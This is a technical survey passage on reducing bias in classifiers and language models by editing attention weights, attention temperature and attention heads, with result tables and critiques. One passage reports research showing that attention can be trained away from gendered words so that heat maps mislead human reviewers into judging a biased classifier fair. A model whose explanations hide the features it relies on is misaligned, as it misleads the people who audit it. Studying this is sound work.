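Lowering attention after training worked better than masking the same words before it, plausibly because masking encourages the classifier to learn proxies. Suppose "she" and "husband" often appear together in nurses' biographies, and "husband" adds no information once the classifier has "she". A classifier trained with both words can rely on "she" alone, so removing "she" afterwards removes that influence. A classifier trained without "she" learns to treat "husband" as evidence for nurse instead. This fits the extra attention on such words that De-Arteaga and colleagues found after scrubbing. Nobody has tested whether it explains the difference between 0.0251 and 0.0616.

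Another possible reason is that the test biographies weren't masked. Mehrabi and colleagues trained the baseline on masked text, but they don't report whether they masked the test biographies too. If they didn't, "she" first appeared in the baseline's input during the test. De-Arteaga and colleagues' network put a lot of attention on "she" in that situation, so the comparison could make masking look less effective than it is.

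Neither approach removes the proxies for gender that a classifier already uses. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that classifiers tended to recognise women better in occupations with more women. In their attention network, the correlation between the gender difference in an occupation's true positive rate and its share of women was 0.82 with gendered words and still 0.74 without them. They plotted how strongly every word correlated with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words wasn't feasible. Lowering the attention on all of them would have the same drawback, since many also indicate the person's occupation.

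### Why the edit fails when an encoder mixes words

The attention edit removes a word only if the word's information hasn't already reached other positions. Mehrabi and colleagues took inspiration for their design from a 2016 classifier by Zhou and colleagues that has a bidirectional LSTM, which would spread each word's information to other positions. However, Mehrabi and colleagues include no encoder in their equations and describe no change to the model for the biographies. The edit should therefore work best on a text classifier like the one they describe.

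Consider the earlier example of a classifier with an encoder, in which the weights were 0.05 for "She" and 0.60 for "R.N.". Replacing "She" with "He" lowered the log-odds from 1.9 to 0.5, mainly because the state at "R.N." contained information about the pronoun. If a developer sets the pronoun's weight to zero and leaves the others alone, the log-odds are

$$0.60 \times 3 = 1.8 \quad \text{for "She"}, \qquad 0.60 \times 1 = 0.6 \quad \text{for "He"}$$

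After the edit, the pronoun gets no attention, but the difference falls only from 1.4 to 1.2 and the individual unfairness only from 0.25 to 0.21.

Pruthi and colleagues tested this with biographies from Wikipedia that they had labelled as female or male by their pronouns. A classifier that used the pronouns could be right every time, while without them the best accuracy was 72.6%. They trained classifiers with an additional penalty,

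$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_t\right)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of positions with pronouns and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the classifier puts more attention on the pronouns. After training, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero. A BiLSTM still identified the gender correctly in over 99% of biographies. A classifier with attention directly on the word embeddings fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

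The BiLSTM result shows that an encoder can carry all the necessary information about a word to other positions, but not how much an ordinary BiLSTM carries. The penalty had trained this BiLSTM to move the information elsewhere, and its attention on pronouns was already below a millionth of a percent, so setting it to zero removed almost nothing. A BiLSTM trained without the penalty put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns, and setting that to zero would probably have had a larger effect.

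In the classifier without an encoder, training offset the penalty in another way, by making the pronouns' embeddings much longer. With the stronger penalty, this classifier put just 0.8% of its attention on pronouns but was still 99.2% accurate, because the longer embeddings made up for the small weights. Lowering the weights after training has an advantage over penalizing them during training, because the embeddings are already fixed and can't lengthen to offset the change.

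Low attention on gendered words can also lead people to think a classifier is fair when it isn't. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students heat maps for BiLSTMs that distinguished physicians from surgeons. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With attention trained away from gendered words, they judged that it had influenced none, although the classifier still relied on gender. They trusted these heat maps nearly as much as the ordinary ones, rating them 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. Three people are too few to estimate how often people would be misled, but a developer who edits the attention weights of a classifier with an encoder could easily produce similarly misleading heat maps.

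### Removing a word inside a transformer

In BERT, other positions can take in information about "She" from the first layer onwards. Setting the classification token's attention to "She" to zero in the last layer doesn't remove that information from them. To remove the word completely, a developer has to block every other token's attention to it in every head and layer. Standard software already does this for padding, the empty tokens that make texts the same length. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, the effect is nearly the same as deleting the word, except that later words keep their original position numbers. As with the simpler classifier, blocking all attention to a word therefore has little advantage over deleting it.

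Pruthi and colleagues built a different barrier into BERT. Gendered words could attend only to other gendered words, and the remaining words only to one another, but the classification token could attend to both sets. In a classifier trained this way, information about "She" can't reach "R.N.", so a developer could remove that information by editing only the classification token's attention. However, the classifier can no longer use the pronouns to interpret the rest of the sentence.

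A gentler version of the edit lowers the attention to a word without removing it. *AtMan* (2023) describes a method that reduces one token's attention scores before the softmax, in all heads and layers, and records how the output changes. The method resembles how Mehrabi and colleagues test one feature at a time, but it is meant to explain predictions rather than make them fairer. A variant suppresses related tokens together, which would help when several words supply the same evidence.

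There appears to be no published replication of the biography experiment on a transformer. The closest successor is ATLAS, a method for large language models. *Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2025) tests it on questions about two people. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer, so an unbiased model should give both the same probability.

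ATLAS finds the person the model favours and the three layers in which the last token of the prompt attends most to that person. It then multiplies this attention by a factor $\lambda$ without rescaling the other weights, much like the decay rate. Starting with the layer that attends most to the favoured person, it lowers $\lambda$ in steps from 1 towards 0.01 and stops when the two probabilities begin to move apart again. It repeats this for the other two layers and runs a new search for every prompt.

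Adiga and colleagues measure bias by dividing the favoured person's probability by the other person's to get a ratio $b$, then averaging $\exp(1 - b)$ over the prompts. The score is 1 when both people are equally likely and 0.37 when one is twice as likely.

| Model | Gender identity questions, before | Gender identity questions, after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.341 | 0.716 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.309 | 0.494 |
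| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.426 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3 | 0.497 | 0.669 |

For GPT-J, ATLAS raised the score by 0.375, while adding an instruction to be fair and impartial raised it by only 0.044. Editing the selected layers worked better than editing randomly chosen ones. The model's text remained about as fluent as before.

These improvements are partly built into the method, because ATLAS chooses each factor by checking the same ratio, on the same prompt, that determines the score. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, so the search can hardly make the score worse. In 53.6% of the gender identity questions, GPT-J chose the other person after the edit, so the method often replaced a strong preference with a weaker one in the opposite direction. The text doesn't answer these questions, so making the two people equally likely is harmless, but the same edit would cause errors if the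 text showed which person was uncomfortable with the phone.

ATLAS is also difficult to apply to occupation classifiers because it needs two named candidates, while a biography describes one person and the classifier chooses between labels. It can also take dozens of passes through the model per prompt, whereas deleting the pronouns from a biography takes one. Other recent work no longer targets individual words. For example, *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) ranks whole attention heads by their contribution to gender bias and modifies the output of the highest-ranked ones.

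## Changing attention temperature and attention heads after training

Mehrabi and colleagues reduced bias by lowering the attention on a list of gendered words. Any such list leaves words out, and a list made for gender doesn't help with race or religion. Other edits make all of a model's attention weights more even or more concentrated, or change what particular attention heads output, so they don't need a word list.

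### Spreading attention during training

Evening out attention to reduce bias began as a training method. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) studied BERT classifiers that detect hate speech. Words that name groups occur in many hateful training examples, so a classifier may learn to treat those words as hateful and flag a sentence like "As a Muslim woman, I agree". The researchers wanted to prevent this without deciding in advance which groups to protect. They reasoned that a classifier that attends to more of the sentence will rely less on one or two words.

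They measured the spread by attention entropy. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to word $j$, averaged over the heads of a layer, the entropy at position $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

It is zero when one word gets all the attention, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ words get equal shares. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda \sum_{\ell} H^{(\ell)}$$

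where the first term measures errors in the labels, $H^{(\ell)}$ is the average entropy over the positions in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours even attention.

A position's entropy describes how widely it spreads its attention, not how much attention a particular word receives. Suppose the position of "R.N." gives "She" only 2% of its attention in our six-word sentence. Spreading the position's attention evenly would raise that share to 17%, so more information about the pronoun would reach "R.N.". More even attention should therefore reduce reliance on a gendered word only where the word was getting more than an equal share.

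The exact formula also makes the measure rather insensitive, because Attanasio and colleagues apply a second softmax to the averaged weights, which already sum to one. In a text of 50 tokens, the entropy is then 3.89 when all the attention is on one token and 3.91 when it is perfectly even. A large $\lambda$ can make up for this small range.

To test for bias, they used templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___", filled with different words for groups. Each word appears equally often in hateful and harmless sentences. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, so 50% is chance level. They computed AUC separately for each word's sentences and averaged the results. The F1 scores in the table are for the hateful class in ordinary test texts.

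| Dataset | AUC on templates, BERT | AUC, entropy training | F1 on test texts, BERT | F1, entropy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 71.0% | 80.1% | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3% | 48.6% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Hate speech with various targets, English | 69.4% | 74.3% | 70.1% | 91.9% |

The improvement on English misogyny is substantial. In Italian, neither classifier could tell hateful templates from harmless ones. The large F1 gain in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of the test texts are hateful and a program that labelled everything hateful would score 93.8%. The classifier trained for high entropy probably labelled nearly all the templates hateful too, since its F1 score there was 67.5% and labelling every template hateful would give 66.7%. AUC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on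 how many cross the threshold for a hateful label.

Attanasio and colleagues also showed why avoiding a word list is useful. They compared their method with one that trains a classifier to give less importance to listed words that name groups of people. On the English misogyny templates, that method's AUC was 78.1% with its full list, but fell to 68.6%, below uncorrected BERT, when they removed "woman" and "women" from the list.

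Entropy can also help identify words that a classifier may rely on too heavily. For an ordinary BERT classifier, Attanasio and colleagues averaged the entropy at each word's position over the training texts and listed the words with the lowest averages. For English misogyny detection, these included "girls" and several insults, but also "shut" and "trying". They recommend such lists as a starting point for finding problems, not as a complete account of the bias.

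### One factor for all the attention weights

Zayed and colleagues doubted that more even attention is always fairer. If a classifier concentrates on stereotyped words, spreading its attention should help. If it already concentrates on relevant words, spreading could give stereotyped ones more influence. They therefore proposed adjusting attention in either direction after training, by multiplying every attention score by a factor $\beta$ before the softmax:

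$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\beta\,\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

They use the same attention temperature, $\beta$, in every layer and leave the model's parameters unchanged. The table shows how $\beta$ changes the attention weights of three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| $\beta$ | Weights | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |
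| 1 (no edit) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.09 |

The edit raises the ratio between any two weights to the power $\beta$. The first word has 2.7 times the weight of the second with no edit, and 55 times with $\beta = 4$. For a given set of scores, a positive $\beta$ cannot change the order of the weights. The order can still change in the higher layers of a transformer, because the edit changes the states those layers use to compute their scores.

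Our nurse example shows why the best direction depends on the classifier. As before, the encoder doesn't mix words, and the attention scores are 2 for either pronoun and 1.5 for "R.N.". The log-odds in favour of nurse are 2 for "She", −2 for "He", 4 for "R.N." and 0 for the other words. The table gives the individual unfairness with these attention scores and with the two scores swapped.

| Word with the highest score | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 4$ |
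|---|---|---|---|
| "She" or "He" | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| "R.N." | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

When the pronoun has the highest score, spreading attention more evenly makes the classifier fairer, while concentrating it makes the classifier so biased that it labels the man a dentist. When "R.N." has the highest score, concentrating attention nearly removes the bias. A developer can't tell which case applies from the entropy alone.

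### Results for sexism and toxicity classifiers

Zayed and colleagues tested the edit on BERT and RoBERTa. They trained classifiers to detect sexism in about 16,000 tweets and toxicity in two sets of comments, about 160,000 from Wikipedia and 1.8 million from Jigsaw. They tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the best demographic parity among those that lowered AUC on validation data by less than 3%.

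The table compares the edit with four methods that change training. Data augmentation adds copies of the training texts with the gender words swapped. Data substitution swaps the gender words of each text with probability one half, so the dataset stays the same size. MABEL trains the model to represent a text and its gender-swapped version similarly. Entropy training is the method by Attanasio and colleagues. The figures are percentage changes in the demographic parity score, averaged over five runs.

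| Dataset and model | Best $\beta$ | Temperature edit | Data augmentation | Data substitution | MABEL | Entropy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, BERT | 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.05 | −3.30 |
| Wikipedia, BERT | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 2.72 | −1.46 |
| Jigsaw, BERT | 0.4 | 2.28 | 2.22 | 1.35 | – | −0.08 |
| Twitter, RoBERTa | 4 | 0.94 | 1.96 | 1.47 | 2.71 | −0.19 |
| Wikipedia, RoBERTa | 9 | 2.32 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 2.46 | 0.27 |
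| Jigsaw, RoBERTa | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 1.00 | – | −0.41 |

BERT was fairest with more even attention on all three datasets, but RoBERTa was fairest with much more concentrated attention on two of them. The RoBERTa results contradict the idea that spreading attention generally reduces bias. Entropy training lowered parity in five of the six cases. When Zayed and colleagues applied the temperature edit to the RoBERTa classifier entropy-trained on Wikipedia, the best $\beta$ was 10, the highest value they tried, so the edit was largely reversing the effect of the training.

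The gains from changing the temperature are small, at most 2.72%. With RoBERTa, data augmentation and substitution both did better on Twitter and Jigsaw, but not on Wikipedia. These differences are uncertain, since augmentation's lead on Twitter is only about 1.5 standard errors. Combining MABEL with a temperature edit improved parity for RoBERTa on Twitter by 3.55%.

The edit's main advantage is speed. Zayed and colleagues report that the other methods take 197% to 285% of the time needed to train the original classifier, while their edit adds almost no time. But these percentages include training the biased classifier first. A developer who uses data augmentation from the start needs only one training run, which takes roughly 40% to 85% longer than ordinary training. The edit therefore saves the most time for someone who already has a trained classifier.

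### What the parity measure can miss

Demographic parity improves whenever a classifier labels fewer texts toxic, even if it remains just as biased in relative terms. Suppose a classifier labels 50% of the templates with female words toxic and 40% of those with male words, a gap of 0.10. If a new temperature lowers all the probabilities so that only 5% and 4% cross the threshold, the gap falls to 0.01. The limit on losses in AUC wouldn't prevent this, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, which can stay the same when they all fall. To tell whether this explains part of the gains, we would need to know how often the edited classifiers used the toxic label, but Zayed and colleagues report only AUC as their measure of classification performance.

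The measure also compares averages, so opposite errors can cancel. If swapping the gender words turns ten harmless labels into toxic ones and ten toxic labels into harmless ones, parity is perfect even though twenty labels changed. Individual unfairness would detect these changes.

Zayed and colleagues measured parity on templates. They acknowledge that the templates are simple, can reveal bias only in the contexts they contain, and leave out non-binary people. The templates are also short, and the effect of $\beta$ depends on text length. Suppose one word has a score of 4 and all the others have scores of 0. In a ten-word text, setting $\beta$ to 0.5 lowers that word's weight from 0.86 to 0.45, about half its original value. In a 200-word text, the weight falls from 0.22 to 0.04, about a sixth. A value of $\beta$ that works well on short templates may therefore have different effects on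 long comments.

Zayed and colleagues also choose $\beta$ by searching 101 values for the best parity score. They don't describe a separate set of templates for measuring the final result. If they used the same templates for both, some of the gain comes from picking the value that happened to suit those sentences.

### Entropy training on real comments

Wang and colleagues tested entropy training on real comments, which avoids some of the problems with templates. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on comments about race, gender or religion separately and on all three together, which gave twelve comparisons of individual unfairness per dataset.

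On Civil Comments, entropy training lowered average individual unfairness in only two of the twelve comparisons. With RoBERTa trained on comments about race, unfairness rose from 2.56 to 3.82. On Jigsaw, entropy training lowered unfairness in six of the twelve comparisons, including all four for religion but only one of the four for race. Data augmentation with swapped words lowered unfairness in all 24 comparisons across the two datasets.

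Measures that compare groups were also inconsistent. For BERT on Civil Comments, entropy training reduced the difference between men and women in the share of toxic comments missed from 12.0 to 7.1 percentage points, but the difference between racial groups rose from 10.0 to 11.7. Accuracy changed by one point or less.

Together with the results from Zayed and colleagues, this is good evidence that higher attention entropy isn't a reliable way to reduce bias. Wang and colleagues didn't test the temperature edit itself. It may do better than entropy training because its direction is adjustable, but someone still has to choose the direction for each classifier by measuring bias. Measuring bias requires swapping words, so choosing $\beta$ requires a word list even though the edit runs without one.

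### Finding the heads that matter

A single temperature for the whole model applies equally to all attention heads, although they do different things. Researchers had already found in 2019 they could remove most of the heads from a translation model without much loss in performance. This suggested another way to reduce bias, which was to find the few heads responsible and change only those.

In 2020, Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to look for such heads in GPT-2. They changed a gendered word in a prompt and recorded the attention weights that a head computed for the changed prompt. They then inserted those weights while the model processed the original prompt. If the model's preference for a stereotyped continuation changed, that head carried part of the effect. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. This procedure measures how the weights affect the output, which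 a heat map does not show. Later work pruned the heads that contributed most to bias.

In *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention*, Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022) looked for biased heads by comparing attention weights directly. They added words such as "he" and "she" after a sentence and compared how much the sentence's words attended to each. In one head of BERT, "doctor" attended much more to "he", and in another, "nurse" attended to "she". They then retrained the model so that the most biased heads gave both words equal attention, while a second objective kept attention within the original sentence close to what it had been.

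This approach needs a word list and retraining. Equal attention weights on "he" and "she" also don't guarantee equal treatment, because their value vectors differ.

### Removing part of a head's output

ROBIN, a method published in July 2026, changes the outputs of attention heads but not their attention weights. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* tests it on pairs of sentences from the WinoBias dataset that differ only in their gendered pronouns. In each sentence, the pronoun refers to one of two people with different occupations.

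For BERT, the method hides the pronoun and records the probabilities the model gives to "he" and "she" in that position. The gap is the average absolute difference between the two probabilities, in percentage points. If the model gives "he" 0.70 and "she" 0.20, the gap is 50.

The method has two stages:

1. It ranks the heads by how strongly the model's error in predicting the pronoun responds to small changes in each head's attention weights. The ranking combines the average size of this gradient with the average of its square, which gives extra credit to heads that respond sharply in only a few sentences.
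2. It runs up to 400 sentence pairs through the model and records how each selected head's output differs between the two versions. It finds the four directions that account for most of this difference and removes them from the head's output whenever the model processes new text.

If the rows of the matrix $V_h$ are the four directions for head $h$, each at right angles to the others and of length one, the new output is

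$$x_h' = x_h - V_h^\top V_h\, x_h$$

For example, suppose a head has two dimensions and outputs (3, 1) for "he" and (1, 1) for "she". The difference is (2, 0), so the direction to remove is (1, 0). After the edit, both outputs are (0, 1). Zeroing the whole head would also make them equal, but it would lose the second number, which is unrelated to gender. In BERT, each head's output has 64 dimensions, and the method removes four and keeps 60.

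The table compares ROBIN with zeroing the 20 heads that have the largest average gradients. The last three columns show how badly each model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. These figures are comparable only between the two BERT models or between the two GPT models.

| Model | Gap, no edit | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Loss, no edit | Loss, heads zeroed | Loss, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
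| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN more than halved BERT's gap without making BERT worse at predicting ordinary text. Zeroing heads narrowed the gap further in the two smaller distilled models but did much more damage, partly because the 20 heads zeroed are more than a quarter of their 72. The two methods select mostly the same heads, so ROBIN probably does less damage because it removes only part of each head's output.

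The ranking is less convincing as a way to locate bias. It measures how much a head matters for predicting "he" and "she", then averages the results. A head that helps the model recognise that a pronoun belongs in the gap could rank highly even if it favours neither gender. Without a comparison with randomly chosen heads, we also can't tell how much the selection contributes to the result.

The gap can also shrink without the model becoming fairer. If the probabilities of "he" and "she" fall from 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.07 and 0.02, the gap falls from 50 to 5 percentage points, but "he" is still 3.5 times as likely. BERT's stable performance on ordinary text makes general damage unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a drop in both pronouns' probabilities.

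The most serious limitation is that ranking the heads, finding the directions and measuring the gap all used sentences from WinoBias. The paper acknowledges that the edit may be specialised to those sentences. On a separate test, StereoSet, both models favoured stereotypes slightly more after the edit. The rate at which they preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype rose from 54.75% to 55.75% for BERT and from 60.16% to 61.68% for GPT-2, where 50% means no preference.

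These models also predict words instead of classifying texts. The experiment tests whether BERT expects "he" or "she" in a sentence about a doctor, not whether "she" makes a classifier more likely to choose "nurse". A developer could apply the second stage to a classifier using biographies with swapped pronouns, but information about "She" could still reach the prediction through the other 124 heads and the residual connections. No one has tested whether removing it from 20 heads would be enough.

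### Heads that carry gender in translation

Removing an attention head that carries information about gender can make a model more biased. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained to translate from English into Italian, French and Spanish. In "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room", the pronoun shows that the housekeeper is a man. An Italian translation has to use a masculine or feminine form for "housekeeper", starting with the article, so the model needs information from the pronoun.

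They ranked the heads by the amount of attention from the translated occupation to the English pronoun. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero and recorded how often the model switched to an article of the wrong gender. They used only sentences that the model had translated correctly before the edit. The table gives the results for Italian.

| Model | Heads removed | Feminine forms that became masculine | Masculine forms that became feminine |
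|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

Across all three languages, removing 0.4% to 2.5% of the heads changed between 19% and 79% of the feminine forms but less than 10% of the masculine ones. Removing up to 20 random heads had little effect, so the changes came from losing these particular heads. Here attention weights were useful for choosing which heads to test.

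The asymmetry probably arises because the models use masculine forms by default. When Manna and colleagues replaced "he" or "she" with "they", the three models chose masculine forms in 73% to 93% of cases in these languages. A model that loses information about the pronoun therefore tends to choose the masculine, which is correct for "he" but wrong for "she". Manna and colleagues add that information about masculine gender may also travel through other parts of the model.

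A similar edit could affect an occupation classifier quite differently. Translating "housekeeper" correctly requires the pronoun, but recognising a nurse whose biography says "R.N." usually doesn't. Removing gender information could make that classifier fairer. Which heads to edit, and whether to edit any, therefore depends on what the task requires as well as on where the information is.

### Raising attention without improving behaviour

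The edits to attention weights assume that changing the attention a word gets will change how much the model uses it. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* by raising attention instead of lowering it. They were studying how language models use earlier text, and some of their evidence suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help carry information forward. If attention to these tokens matters, increasing it should help.

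They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention scores of these tokens in every layer and head before the softmax. This is the same operation as lowering a word's weight by a decay rate and rescaling, except that it raises the weight. Setting $\delta = 2$ multiplies each chosen token's weight by 7.4 before rescaling. The measured attention on these tokens rose by only 16% to 24%, probably because so many tokens got the same boost and the weights must sum to 1.

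The change brought little or no benefit. GPT-2 and the Llama model with about 1 billion parameters didn't improve significantly at any distance. OPT, a language model of similar size, improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points when the relevant text was 10 to 30 tokens away and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens, for a net effect of about zero. A larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs.

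In a separate experiment, inserting commas at clause boundaries did help several of the models. Dangal and Shakya's explanation for the difference is that a new comma gives the model another position at which to compute and store information, while extra attention to an existing comma only passes on more of what is already there. They conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their states rather than the amount of attention they get.

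They also argue that attention doesn't predict how well models retrieve facts, but their comparison between models doesn't support this. Attention fell more steeply with distance in Llama than in OPT, and Llama was also worse at retrieving a fact 80 tokens back (58.5% against 84.0%), as one would expect if attention mattered. The attention boost is better evidence because it changes attention within the same model.

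Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, so the boost may have been weaker at the longer distances where they found no benefit. The tokens they chose, such as "the" and the comma, are also among the most frequent. Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequent words in BERT tend to have short value vectors. If the same is true of these models, more weight on such tokens adds little to the weighted sum, and a small effect is unsurprising. A rarer word such as "Muslim" could have a longer vector, so changing its weight in a classifier could have a larger effect.

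Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution when editing attention to reduce bias, because Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights without making the models use the text any better.
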